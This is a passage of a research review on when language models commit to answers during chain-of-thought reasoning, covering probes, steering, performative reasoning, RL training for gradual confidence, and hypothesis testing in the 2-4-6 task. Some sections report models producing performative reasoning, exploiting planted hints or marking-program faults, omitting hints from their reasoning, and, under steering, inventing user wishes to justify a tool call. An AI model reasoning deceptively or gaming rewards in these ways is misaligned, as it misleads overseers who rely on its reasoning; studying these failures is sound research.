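These replies show that a model can write a fluent justification for an answer that researchers have pushed it towards. They are weaker evidence about when a model normally chooses its answer, because the steering continued through the final answer and may have acted partly on it directly. Cox and colleagues also found that the early answer was easy to override. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models usually kept their answers. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong option, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect.

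In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. Such models may reach more of their answers during the chain of thought, but this does not hold for every kind of decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model with software tools would use one or reply directly. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. Their accuracy fell early in the chain and then recovered.

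Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of these choices in thinking mode, depending on the model, the test and the direction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available could only set the volume. The model explained that it could not play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on this test. In 53 of those cases, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or wishes that the user never expressed.

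### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answering and probes to two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check, as the chain of thought grew, whether the text had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the final answer long before Gemini finds one in the text, the reasoning model is writing as though it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

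They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The team compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the chain. The difference between the two rates is near zero when the text and the internal activity gain information at the same pace:

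| | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was therefore performative on easy questions but hardly performative on hard ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, so question difficulty alone does not explain how performative a model's reasoning is.

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A confident probe reading can still be reversed later in the chain. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

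Passages in which the model reconsiders or backtracks were about half as common per step in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such passages reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference partly supports this interpretation, but the model still sometimes wrote as if it had doubts when the probe showed none. The team also found that neither a change in the probe nor a change of mind in the text consistently came first.

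Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which an answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of the chain and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle suddenly. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the chain, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often assigned fairly high confidence to a different answer and then dropped it. After the boundary, they kept writing doubts and checks, but the forced answer rarely changed.

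The team then tested whether the later text matters by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

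Scalena and colleagues conclude that reasoning after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. Their results suggest a little influence rather than none, because heavy changes to the later text still altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because in the runs with changes before the boundary, the team removed the rest of the chain, including any later text that might have corrected the damage.

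They also found that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on task difficulty, which seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. This may be because they left out every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and these are the questions on which Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative reasoning.

### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

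A chain of thought often mentions several possible answers. Just before the model writes one of them, its internal activity must contain the information needed to produce that word, so a probe may detect the next word rather than the final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two with puzzles in which the model weighs several named candidates. Using the model's activity just before it first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer.

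In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%. Chance was 23.4% for the first and 18.6% for the second. It was higher for the first because the next name was always a wrong candidate, which left one fewer option. Han and colleagues subtract chance from each score and compare the results:

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

The probes predicted the next word very well but could barely predict the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, with a difference of 0.58. The probe predicted the final answer well only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

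The choice of puzzles makes this result more likely, because models can't solve them without working through the steps. Llama 3.1 8B scored no better than chance when it had to answer at once, so there was probably no early decision to find. On MMLU questions, with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and a different kind of probe, the pattern reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change caused the reversal. The objection is also weaker against Cox and colleagues, whose probes read the model's activity before the reasoning began, usually well before the model named an answer.

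*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) raises a different objection. Dalton forced three training stages of the Olmo 3 7B model to answer addition problems at points throughout their working. The models could often give the right sum immediately after the question, but their accuracy then fell sharply, stayed low or unstable for much of the working, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the forced answers were right and stayed right from then on. A model can therefore have a right answer available at the start without being committed to it.

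The dip may come partly from forced answering. When the method interrupts a calculation, the model may write down a partial result even if it still has the information it needs for the full sum. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues saw a similar early dip with probes, which do not interrupt the model.

Dalton also tested whether the information probes can read from a model's activity controls its answer. Probes applied to the activity just before the working began predicted with 71% to 74% accuracy whether a column would receive a carried digit, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But steering along the direction the probe had found did not make the model behave as if the carry had changed.

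### When the settled answer is wrong

Most of the evidence so far concerns right answers. Cox and colleagues steered only replies that had started out right, Han and colleagues used only correct solutions to their puzzles, and Scalena and colleagues kept only chains that had made the model more confident in the correct answer. Settling early on a right answer is harmless, and stopping there saves computation. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

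Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, collected multiple-choice questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong after reasoning. They scored the answer options at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the model ranked its eventual wrong answer first by the midpoint and kept it there at every later check.

On average, the right option was slightly ahead at the start, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead to the end.

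About two thirds of the errors did not settle by the midpoint. Many of the 33.8% that did may not have reflected a confident preference, because an option can rank first with a low probability, as the averages show. The measurement covers only errors, so it does not show whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones.

In a small sample of errors from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B seems to have settled on its wrong answers later than on its right ones. In the task that compared two sums, it settled on eight of its ten wrong answers early, an average of 18.6 tokens before writing them. The average for all the answers it settled on early was 31 tokens.

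Pan and colleagues also checked whether the image still supported the right option. They replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated image and measured how much each option's probability changed. By the end of the chain, the original image raised the probability of the right option by 0.074 and that of the wrong one by only 0.015. The model was still using the evidence for the right answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

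They then left the reasoning unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to the relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and test, by 2.6 points on average. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shift corrected only 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and turned 1.4% to 3.4% of the right answers wrong.

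*When Confidence Rises Too Early* found that early confidence can accompany flawed reasoning, but a model can also go wrong by abandoning a correct first answer. Dalton took ten addition problems that two training stages of Olmo 3 solved correctly without any working, then gave both stages the same problems with working that ended in a wrong sum. The earlier stage repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems, and the later one on seven.

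## Training models not to settle on an answer early

A wrong start can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has plenty of room to recover. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek V3.2 on Bridges, a puzzle about linking numbered islands. They gave the model roughly the first 15% of a solution and asked it to finish. When they replaced these moves with the start of a wrong path, accuracy fell by 20.8 points, and by 11.3 points on a second puzzle. They also tried eleven prompts on Bridges, including worked examples, advice on planning and demonstrations of how to recover from a mistake, but none clearly beat the plain prompt on the hardest puzzles.

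Training might help if prompts do not. Progressive confidence shaping, a method from May 2026, rewards a model for gradually becoming more confident in the right answer as it reasons. The work began with a way to measure how early a model's confidence forms.

### Measuring how early confidence forms

The developers forced the model to answer at eleven evenly spaced points in each chain of thought, from before the first word to the end. At each point they recorded how often its answer matched the one it reached after the full chain, and they treated this rate as the model's confidence.

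They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain. With eleven checkpoints and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{11 \times (11^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{220}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a checkpoint's place in the chain and the rank of its confidence. If confidence rises at every checkpoint, $\rho$ is 1. The developers call a chain prematurely confident if $\rho$ is below a threshold, by default 0.4, and progressively confident otherwise.

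An invented chain has confidences of 0.90, 0.97, 0.94, 0.99, 0.92, 0.96, 0.91, 0.98, 0.93, 0.95 and 1.00. The squared rank differences add up to 148, so $\rho$ is 0.33 and the chain counts as premature. That label seems right, because the model was 90% sure before it wrote anything. But the same eleven values in increasing order would give a $\rho$ of 1 and count as progressive, because rank correlation ignores how high the confidence is. $\rho$ can also be low when a model wavers and never settles on an answer, which is the opposite of premature commitment.

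To find out whether early confidence goes with bad reasoning, the developers had OpenAI's o3-mini split each chain into single claims and check each claim against the question and the earlier claims. It looked for flaws such as misreadings, ignored evidence and contradictions. On commonsense questions, it found 0.47 flaws per premature chain and 0.17 per progressive one. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the figures were 2.78 and 2.50, a ratio of only 1.1. The table shows critical flaws, the ones that directly affect the answer:

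| Questions | Premature | Progressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.1 |
| Law school admission puzzles (LSAT) | 4.75 | 3.71 | 1.3 |
| Murder mysteries and similar (MuSR) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.1 |

The link is therefore strong for one kind of question and weak for two others, and it also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the total for commonsense questions is 0.24 flaws against 0.19. On MuSR, the order of the two groups reverses at some thresholds.

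Among chains that reached the right answer, premature ones contained flaws more often than progressive ones. The developers compared only right answers because premature chains end in wrong answers more often, and wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning. On commonsense questions, 10.0% of the premature chains had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the progressive ones. On GPQA the shares were 71.4% and 56.8%, although this difference shrinks to 3.5 points at a threshold of 0.5.

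One flawed chain answered a question about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". This flaw is obvious, but o3-mini's judgments are not always so easy to confirm. When DeepSeek-R1 checked the chains instead, the gap on commonsense questions narrowed, with flaws found in 30.0% of premature chains and 20.4% of progressive ones. On the other tests, DeepSeek-R1 found flaws in about 90% of chains or more, so the share of flawed chains no longer distinguished the two groups.

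*When Confidence Rises Too Early* avoids needing a judge by planting the shortcuts. Some models received a hint that contained the answer, and others trained with an exploitable fault in the marking program. A reasoning chain counts as a shortcut if its answer passes only when the hint or fault is present. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, early confidence separated shortcuts from genuine reasoning with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.95. This is good evidence that early confidence can reveal an answer the model did not work out, but it is less informative about ordinary errors, where nobody has given the model an answer.

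### Rewarding gradual confidence

Progressive confidence shaping modifies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and training makes its more successful replies more likely. The developers used a version called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, eight in these experiments. Each reply earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

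$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of the eight replies are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right replies get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token of a reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A correct guess with a bad justification gets the same advantage as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

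The new method adds a second ingredient. The developers force an answer at six points in each reply, from 0% to 100% of the chain. This time they record $c_k$, how often the model gives the *correct* answer at point $k$, whatever answer it ends up with. They multiply these values by a decreasing set of weights $w_k$, add them up, and subtract a multiple of the result from the advantage:

$$A_i' = A_i - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k$$

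The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The first row below gives the actual weights, and the others are invented chains.

| | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w_k$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Right, early | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.14 |
| Right, gradual | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.77 |
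| Wrong throughout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Right, then abandoned | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.67 |

The score for the early chain is 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.09 − 0.10 − 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.14. With $\eta$ at 0.1, its advantage rises by 0.014, a smaller bonus than the gradual chain's 0.077. A chain that moves steadily towards the right answer always gets a bonus or nothing. The adjustment, which the developers call a penalty, lowers a chain's advantage only if the chain loses the right answer along the way, as the last one does.

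The third chain matters most for confident errors. A model that settles on a wrong answer immediately and stays fully confident in it has a $c_k$ of zero throughout, so its score is also zero. The method discourages this premature commitment only indirectly, by favouring replies that make progress, and adds no penalty beyond the ordinary loss of reward. It also does not teach a model to state its confidence accurately.

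When all eight replies are wrong, their ordinary advantages are all zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. With the adjustment, a failed reply that came close to the right answer midway still earns some credit.

### What the training achieved

The main experiments used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers using basic arithmetic. For example, if the numbers are 467, 55 and 524 and the target is 936, a solution is (467 + 524) − 55. The easy version has four numbers up to 10 and targets up to 50, and the hard version has numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. The developers also trained models on science questions and competition mathematics. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

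| Test | Model | Ordinary RL | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy (Pass@1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, hard (Pass@1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Science questions (accuracy) | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions (accuracy) | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions (accuracy) | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics (Pass@1) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
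| AIME 2025 (Pass@64) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (Pass@64) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Part of the 42-point gain on hard Countdown comes from the credit for failed replies. The gain was still 24 points when the developers applied the adjustment only to right answers, so they conclude that discouraging early confidence is useful in itself.

That conclusion needs some caution. In the hard version $\eta$ was only 0.01, so the adjustment could never change an advantage by more than 0.009, while nonzero ordinary advantages are at least about 40 times as large. A 24-point gain from such a small adjustment is surprising. Perhaps ordinary training on this task sometimes succeeds and sometimes collapses, and a small change can determine which happens. The baseline is also uncertain. The developers put it at about 30% when describing the set-up, which would reduce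 the full gain to about 31 points. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is luck.

The mathematics tests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, have 30 problems each, so the percentage gain on each amounts to only two more problems solved. The developers also used the HMMT results to decide which stage of training to evaluate, so HMMT was not an independent test. The gains on science questions are more convincing because they appear at all three model sizes.

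Reasoning improved along with accuracy. On hard Countdown, the share of reasoning chains with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Much of this drop reflects the gain in accuracy, because the checking program counts every wrong final equation as a flaw. Among chains with correct answers, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. For the smallest science model, it fell from 58.3% to 43.4%.

The developers also gave the 7B mathematics model problems with misleading hints. After the new training, it mentioned the hint in 22.2% of its chains on AIME problems, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training. The model still left out the hint in most chains, but the developers take the increase as a sign that its written reasoning reflects more of what influences its answers. It may not be, because *Monitorability as a Free Gift (2026)* found that reinforcement learning can make chains of thought more useful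 for monitoring without making the answers depend more on the reasoning.

### Why ordinary training can encourage early answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown sometimes removed the reasoning altogether. In a puzzle with larger numbers, one model was asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. It wrote only "261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406" as its reasoning and gave that as its answer, but the left side equals 504. It then repeated the end-of-answer marker 44 times.

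The developers explain such cases with two quantities. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by working towards an answer instead of settling on one early. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to write such gradual chains near the start of training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes, so the model has few examples to learn from if gradual chains are rare. Training also favours these chains only weakly if they add little accuracy.

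Harder problems lower accessibility, because valid chains of reasoning become harder to write. Utility rises with difficulty at first, because guessing stops working, but falls again once the model fails whatever it does. On very hard problems, both are low, which can push a model towards early answers.

The developers estimated utility by training one model to become confident gradually and another to become confident early, then comparing their accuracy. They estimated accessibility by measuring how early confidence formed at a checkpoint near the start of training. They compared four versions of Countdown. Of two versions with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence, and of two with similar accessibility, the one with higher utility did. Two comparisons are weak support for a general account. The accessibility comparison is also partly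 circular, because it uses early confidence near the start of training to predict early confidence at the end.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, cut its chains of thought short, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the influence of the reasoning on the answer. *RFEval* (2026), which compares differently trained versions of two 7B models, also found that this kind of training can make written reasoning less faithful.

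Two of Yu and colleagues' experiments fit the two quantities well, namely how much reasoning helps and how accessible good chains are. To test whether reasoning helped, they trained models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up with little influence on the answer and little useful content, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points. In the second experiment, they chose eight tasks on which reasoning had almost no influence and trained the model on a few example chains from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the influence of the reasoning rose during reinforcement learning to about 0.4 on their scale, compared with 0.05 without examples, and accuracy also rose. Making good chains more accessible seems to have been enough to make the model use them.

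Their results also show that ordinary training does not always cause the problem. On their version of Countdown, with a Qwen model of the same size, ordinary training increased the influence of the reasoning.

No other team appears to have repeated the progressive confidence shaping experiments, but Yu and colleagues tried a similar method, rewarding the model directly for reasoning that changed its answer. The reasoning regained its influence on the answer, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy had started near zero. Unlike progressive confidence shaping, this reward doesn't track whether the model is getting closer to the right answer. That information may explain much of the gain on hard Countdown.

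### When early confidence is justified

Settling early is often harmless when a model can already answer the question correctly. Progressive confidence shaping nevertheless gives a smaller bonus to a reply that finds the right answer a fifth of the way through its chain than to one that finds it only near the end. The first checkpoint contributes little to this problem. It comes before any reasoning, so its true value is the same for all eight replies to a question and cannot favour one over another.

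In some models, early confidence is a sign that the answer will be right. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B's confidence on AIME problems. Chains that led to right answers often reached high confidence well before the end, while confidence in chains that led to wrong answers tended to fluctuate. The correct chains averaged about 12,000 tokens and the incorrect ones more than 25,000. Early confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than late confidence did, because late in a chain the model had usually become surer of its wrong answers as well.

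This does not contradict the link between early confidence and flaws, since a right answer can come with flawed reasoning. But a chain whose confidence fluctuates can also have a low rank correlation, so some chains that the developers counted as prematurely confident may not have settled on an answer early. The same difficulty affects their finding that premature confidence becomes more common from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. Larger models may settle too soon more often, or they may be able to answer more of the questions without reasoning. The trend also holds among right answers, which fits either explanation. Nobody can safely assume that it continues from 8 billion parameters to the leading models.

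Dai, Yang and Si (2025) used the opposite incentive in *S-GRPO*. They forced answers at eight random points in a single chain and gave the first right answer a reward of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote 35% to 61% fewer tokens, and each model's average accuracy rose, by between 0.7 and 6.1 points. The early reward explains little of the 6.1-point gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning gave that model nearly the same accuracy. These models had already learned to reason at length, whereas the Countdown model had not, so the two incentives may suit different stages of training.

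Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, avoid the choice between early and late by treating right and wrong confidence differently. After each step of reasoning, they measure the model's confidence in its current answer ($\text{Conf}$) and the probability it gives the correct one ($\text{Acc}$), and combine them:

$$\Phi = 1.5 \times \text{Acc} \times \text{Conf} + 0.5 \times \text{Acc} - \text{Conf}$$

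A model scores 1 when it is sure and right, −1 when it is sure and wrong, and about 0 when it has no idea. Training rewards steps that raise the score and penalises steps that lower it, so a chain of reasoning that settles on a wrong answer loses credit at that step. Progressive confidence shaping has no such penalty. The method also reduces the reward for checking after the model has solved the problem, because such checking sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On six tests, a 7B model trained this way averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.7% for a strong version of ordinary reinforcement learning, and its replies were 17% shorter. Two other models gained less than one point in accuracy.

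*Confident First, Reflective Second (2026)* deals with the same risk in models that answer questions about videos, then check their answer and confirm or revise it. If training rewards only the final result, a model can give a careless first answer without penalty as long as it fixes it later. The method therefore scores the first answer on its own accuracy, and gives it more weight whenever that accuracy falls below a set minimum.

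## Looking for confirmation in the 2-4-6 number task

A model that settles on an answer early can still drop it if it later looks for evidence against it. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) studied whether people look for such evidence. Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), each with a reason, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could continue, up to a limit of 45 minutes.

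The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one announced nothing. The most common first mistake was "numbers increasing by two". In the end, 21 students found the rule.

Two of Wason's records show how such a mistake persists. Both students began with 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, and were told each time that the numbers fitted the rule. One of them next tried 1, 3, 5, which also fitted, and announced the rule that each number is two more than the one before. Every triple she had tried went up by two, so she could not tell that other triples fitted too. She announced three more wrong rules, all about equal steps, before she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the right one.

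The other student tried 3, 5, 7 and then 1, 2, 3. The second triple fitted even though its numbers go up by one, so the rule could not require steps of two. He then tried 3, 2, 1, which did not fit, and after four more triples he announced the right rule.

Wason called a triple compatible if it fit the reasons a student had given and incompatible if it didn't. Students whose first announcement was right had tried an average of 1.79 incompatible triples for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students tried eight triples before announcing, while the others tried fewer than four.

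Students also seemed to commit to a hypothesis too early. In 18 of the 22 wrong first announcements, the rule included the reason the student had given for the first triple. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases.

Wason considered whether students had simply assumed that only one rule could fit, as in the number-series puzzles they knew. That assumption could explain a first wrong announcement, but not why nine students announced two or more wrong rules.

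### When a compatible test is a good test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, object that choosing compatible tests is not a fault in itself. They call this habit the positive test strategy, and argue that its value depends on how the hypothesis relates to the real rule. Suppose someone's hypothesis is "increasing by two":

| Real rule | The hypothesis is | Compatible test that refutes it | Incompatible test that refutes it |
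|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | none | 2, 4, 7 (fits the rule) |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| Increasing consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | none |

A hypothesis can also have no overlap with the real rule, in which case testing any example that fits the hypothesis refutes it. This cannot happen in Wason's game if the hypothesis fits 2, 4, 6, because those numbers also fit the real rule.

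The first row of the table represents Wason's game, in which every compatible test gets a "yes". Some incompatible tests don't help either. The triple 6, 4, 2, for example, gets a "no", which both the wrong hypothesis and the right rule predict.

Outside this game, compatible tests are often the better choice. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that fit the real rule, and suppose that the hypothesis covers the same share. The cases it wrongly includes are then as numerous as those it wrongly leaves out. If $z^+$ is the chance that a compatible test refutes the hypothesis and $z^-$ the chance that an incompatible test does, then

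$$p\,z^+ = (1-p)\,z^- \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{z^+}{z^-} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose a disease affects 100 people in a town of 10,000, and a doctor's hypothesis about who gets it picks out 100 people, of whom 40 are ill. Examining someone in this group refutes the hypothesis 60% of the time, by turning up a healthy person. Examining someone outside it refutes the hypothesis only 0.6% of the time, by turning up one of the 60 missed patients among 9,900 people. Compatible tests have this advantage whenever fewer than half the cases have the property being predicted, as with most diseases and faults.

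In Wason's game, about a sixth of all triples fit the rule (increasing numbers), while very few fit the hypothesis (numbers increasing by exactly two). Every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule, so the chance that a compatible triple exposes the mistake, $z^+$, is zero. A randomly chosen incompatible triple exposes it about one time in six. Preferring compatible tests is therefore harmful when the hypothesis is too narrow, but it can be sensible otherwise.

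### Language models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game for eight models. They ran three of them, all Qwen3 models, with thinking mode both on and off, for a total of eleven settings. Each game started from a triple that fitted four rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its best guess at the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Unlike Wason's students, it got no feedback on its guesses. It won if any guess was right.

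The team used a program to check whether each triple fitted the model's latest guess, then divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. The models ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones in all eleven settings, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Their win rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher ratios were associated with more wins across models and prompts.

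Thinking mode is an exception to this pattern. It raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratios. Qwen3-32B won 41% of games, up from 33%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The first guesses help explain this. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B named the right rule before any test in 22.5% of games and found it later in another 10%. With thinking, it named the rule before any test in 15% of games and found it later in another 26%. Thinking lowered the share of incompatible tests, but the model seems to have learned more from its tests overall. The two smaller Qwen3 models show the same pattern. GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, won 11% of its games, all with its first guess, before any test.

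The ratio is also hard to compare between the two modes because the program cannot determine why a triple fails to fit the model's guess. After guessing that all the numbers were prime, one model proposed 2, 4, 35. This could be a deliberate test or an arithmetic slip, and a model that answers at once probably makes more slips.

Klayman and Ha's objection also applies. Some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and when a model's guess is too broad, only compatible tests can show the error. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their rules are generally broad, but they did not record whether each guess was too narrow or too broad.

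### How often the models' hypotheses are too narrow

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) makes this criticism and presents a game designed to address it. The game uses words instead of numbers, partly because models' training data very likely includes the 2-4-6 task. A model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to find the category they share. The hidden category is broad ("animal"), but the examples come from a narrower one inside it ("vertebrate"), so the model's first hypothesis tends to be too narrow. The model has 20 turns, and on each it either tests three new items or guesses the category.

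Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano winning only 12%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues classified each test by the result the model expected, to avoid counting mistakes as attempts at refutation. Models without extended reasoning expected a "yes" in 66% to 82% of their tests. The share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. These two models mostly tried to refute their hypotheses, so not all language models prefer confirming tests.

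The models won less often when they chose more compatible tests. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the chance of winning falls from about 88% when every test is incompatible to about 10% when every test is compatible. This is a correlation, and hard games may produce both more compatible tests and more losses. But one finding supports a causal reading, because the models' hypotheses were often narrower than the rule, and only an incompatible test can refute such a hypothesis. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare the hypothesis with the rule at every test, and for almost all the models the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests.

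Bertolazzi and colleagues also measured how often tests refuted a wrong hypothesis. The rate was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick, and it tended to be lower for models that ran a larger share of compatible tests (a rank correlation of −0.94). Klayman and Ha's objection therefore does not apply to most of the failures in this game. It may apply to failures elsewhere, because this game was designed so that hypotheses would start out too narrow.

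Llama 4 Maverick got its evidence differently, by guessing the rule and learning from the reply when a guess was wrong. It made almost seven guesses per game, the most of any model. Wason had wondered whether some of his students were also letting the experimenter refute their rules for them.

Other failures had little to do with the choice of test. GPT-5.2-Chat's hypotheses only partly overlapped the real category 27 percentage points more often in the games it lost than in the games it won. Either kind of test can refute such a hypothesis, so the difficulty was thinking of a better one. In 92% of its lost games, the model considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. The stronger models sometimes had the right hypothesis but dropped it or ran out of turns before guessing, which is the opposite of premature commitment.

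### Two remedies from psychology

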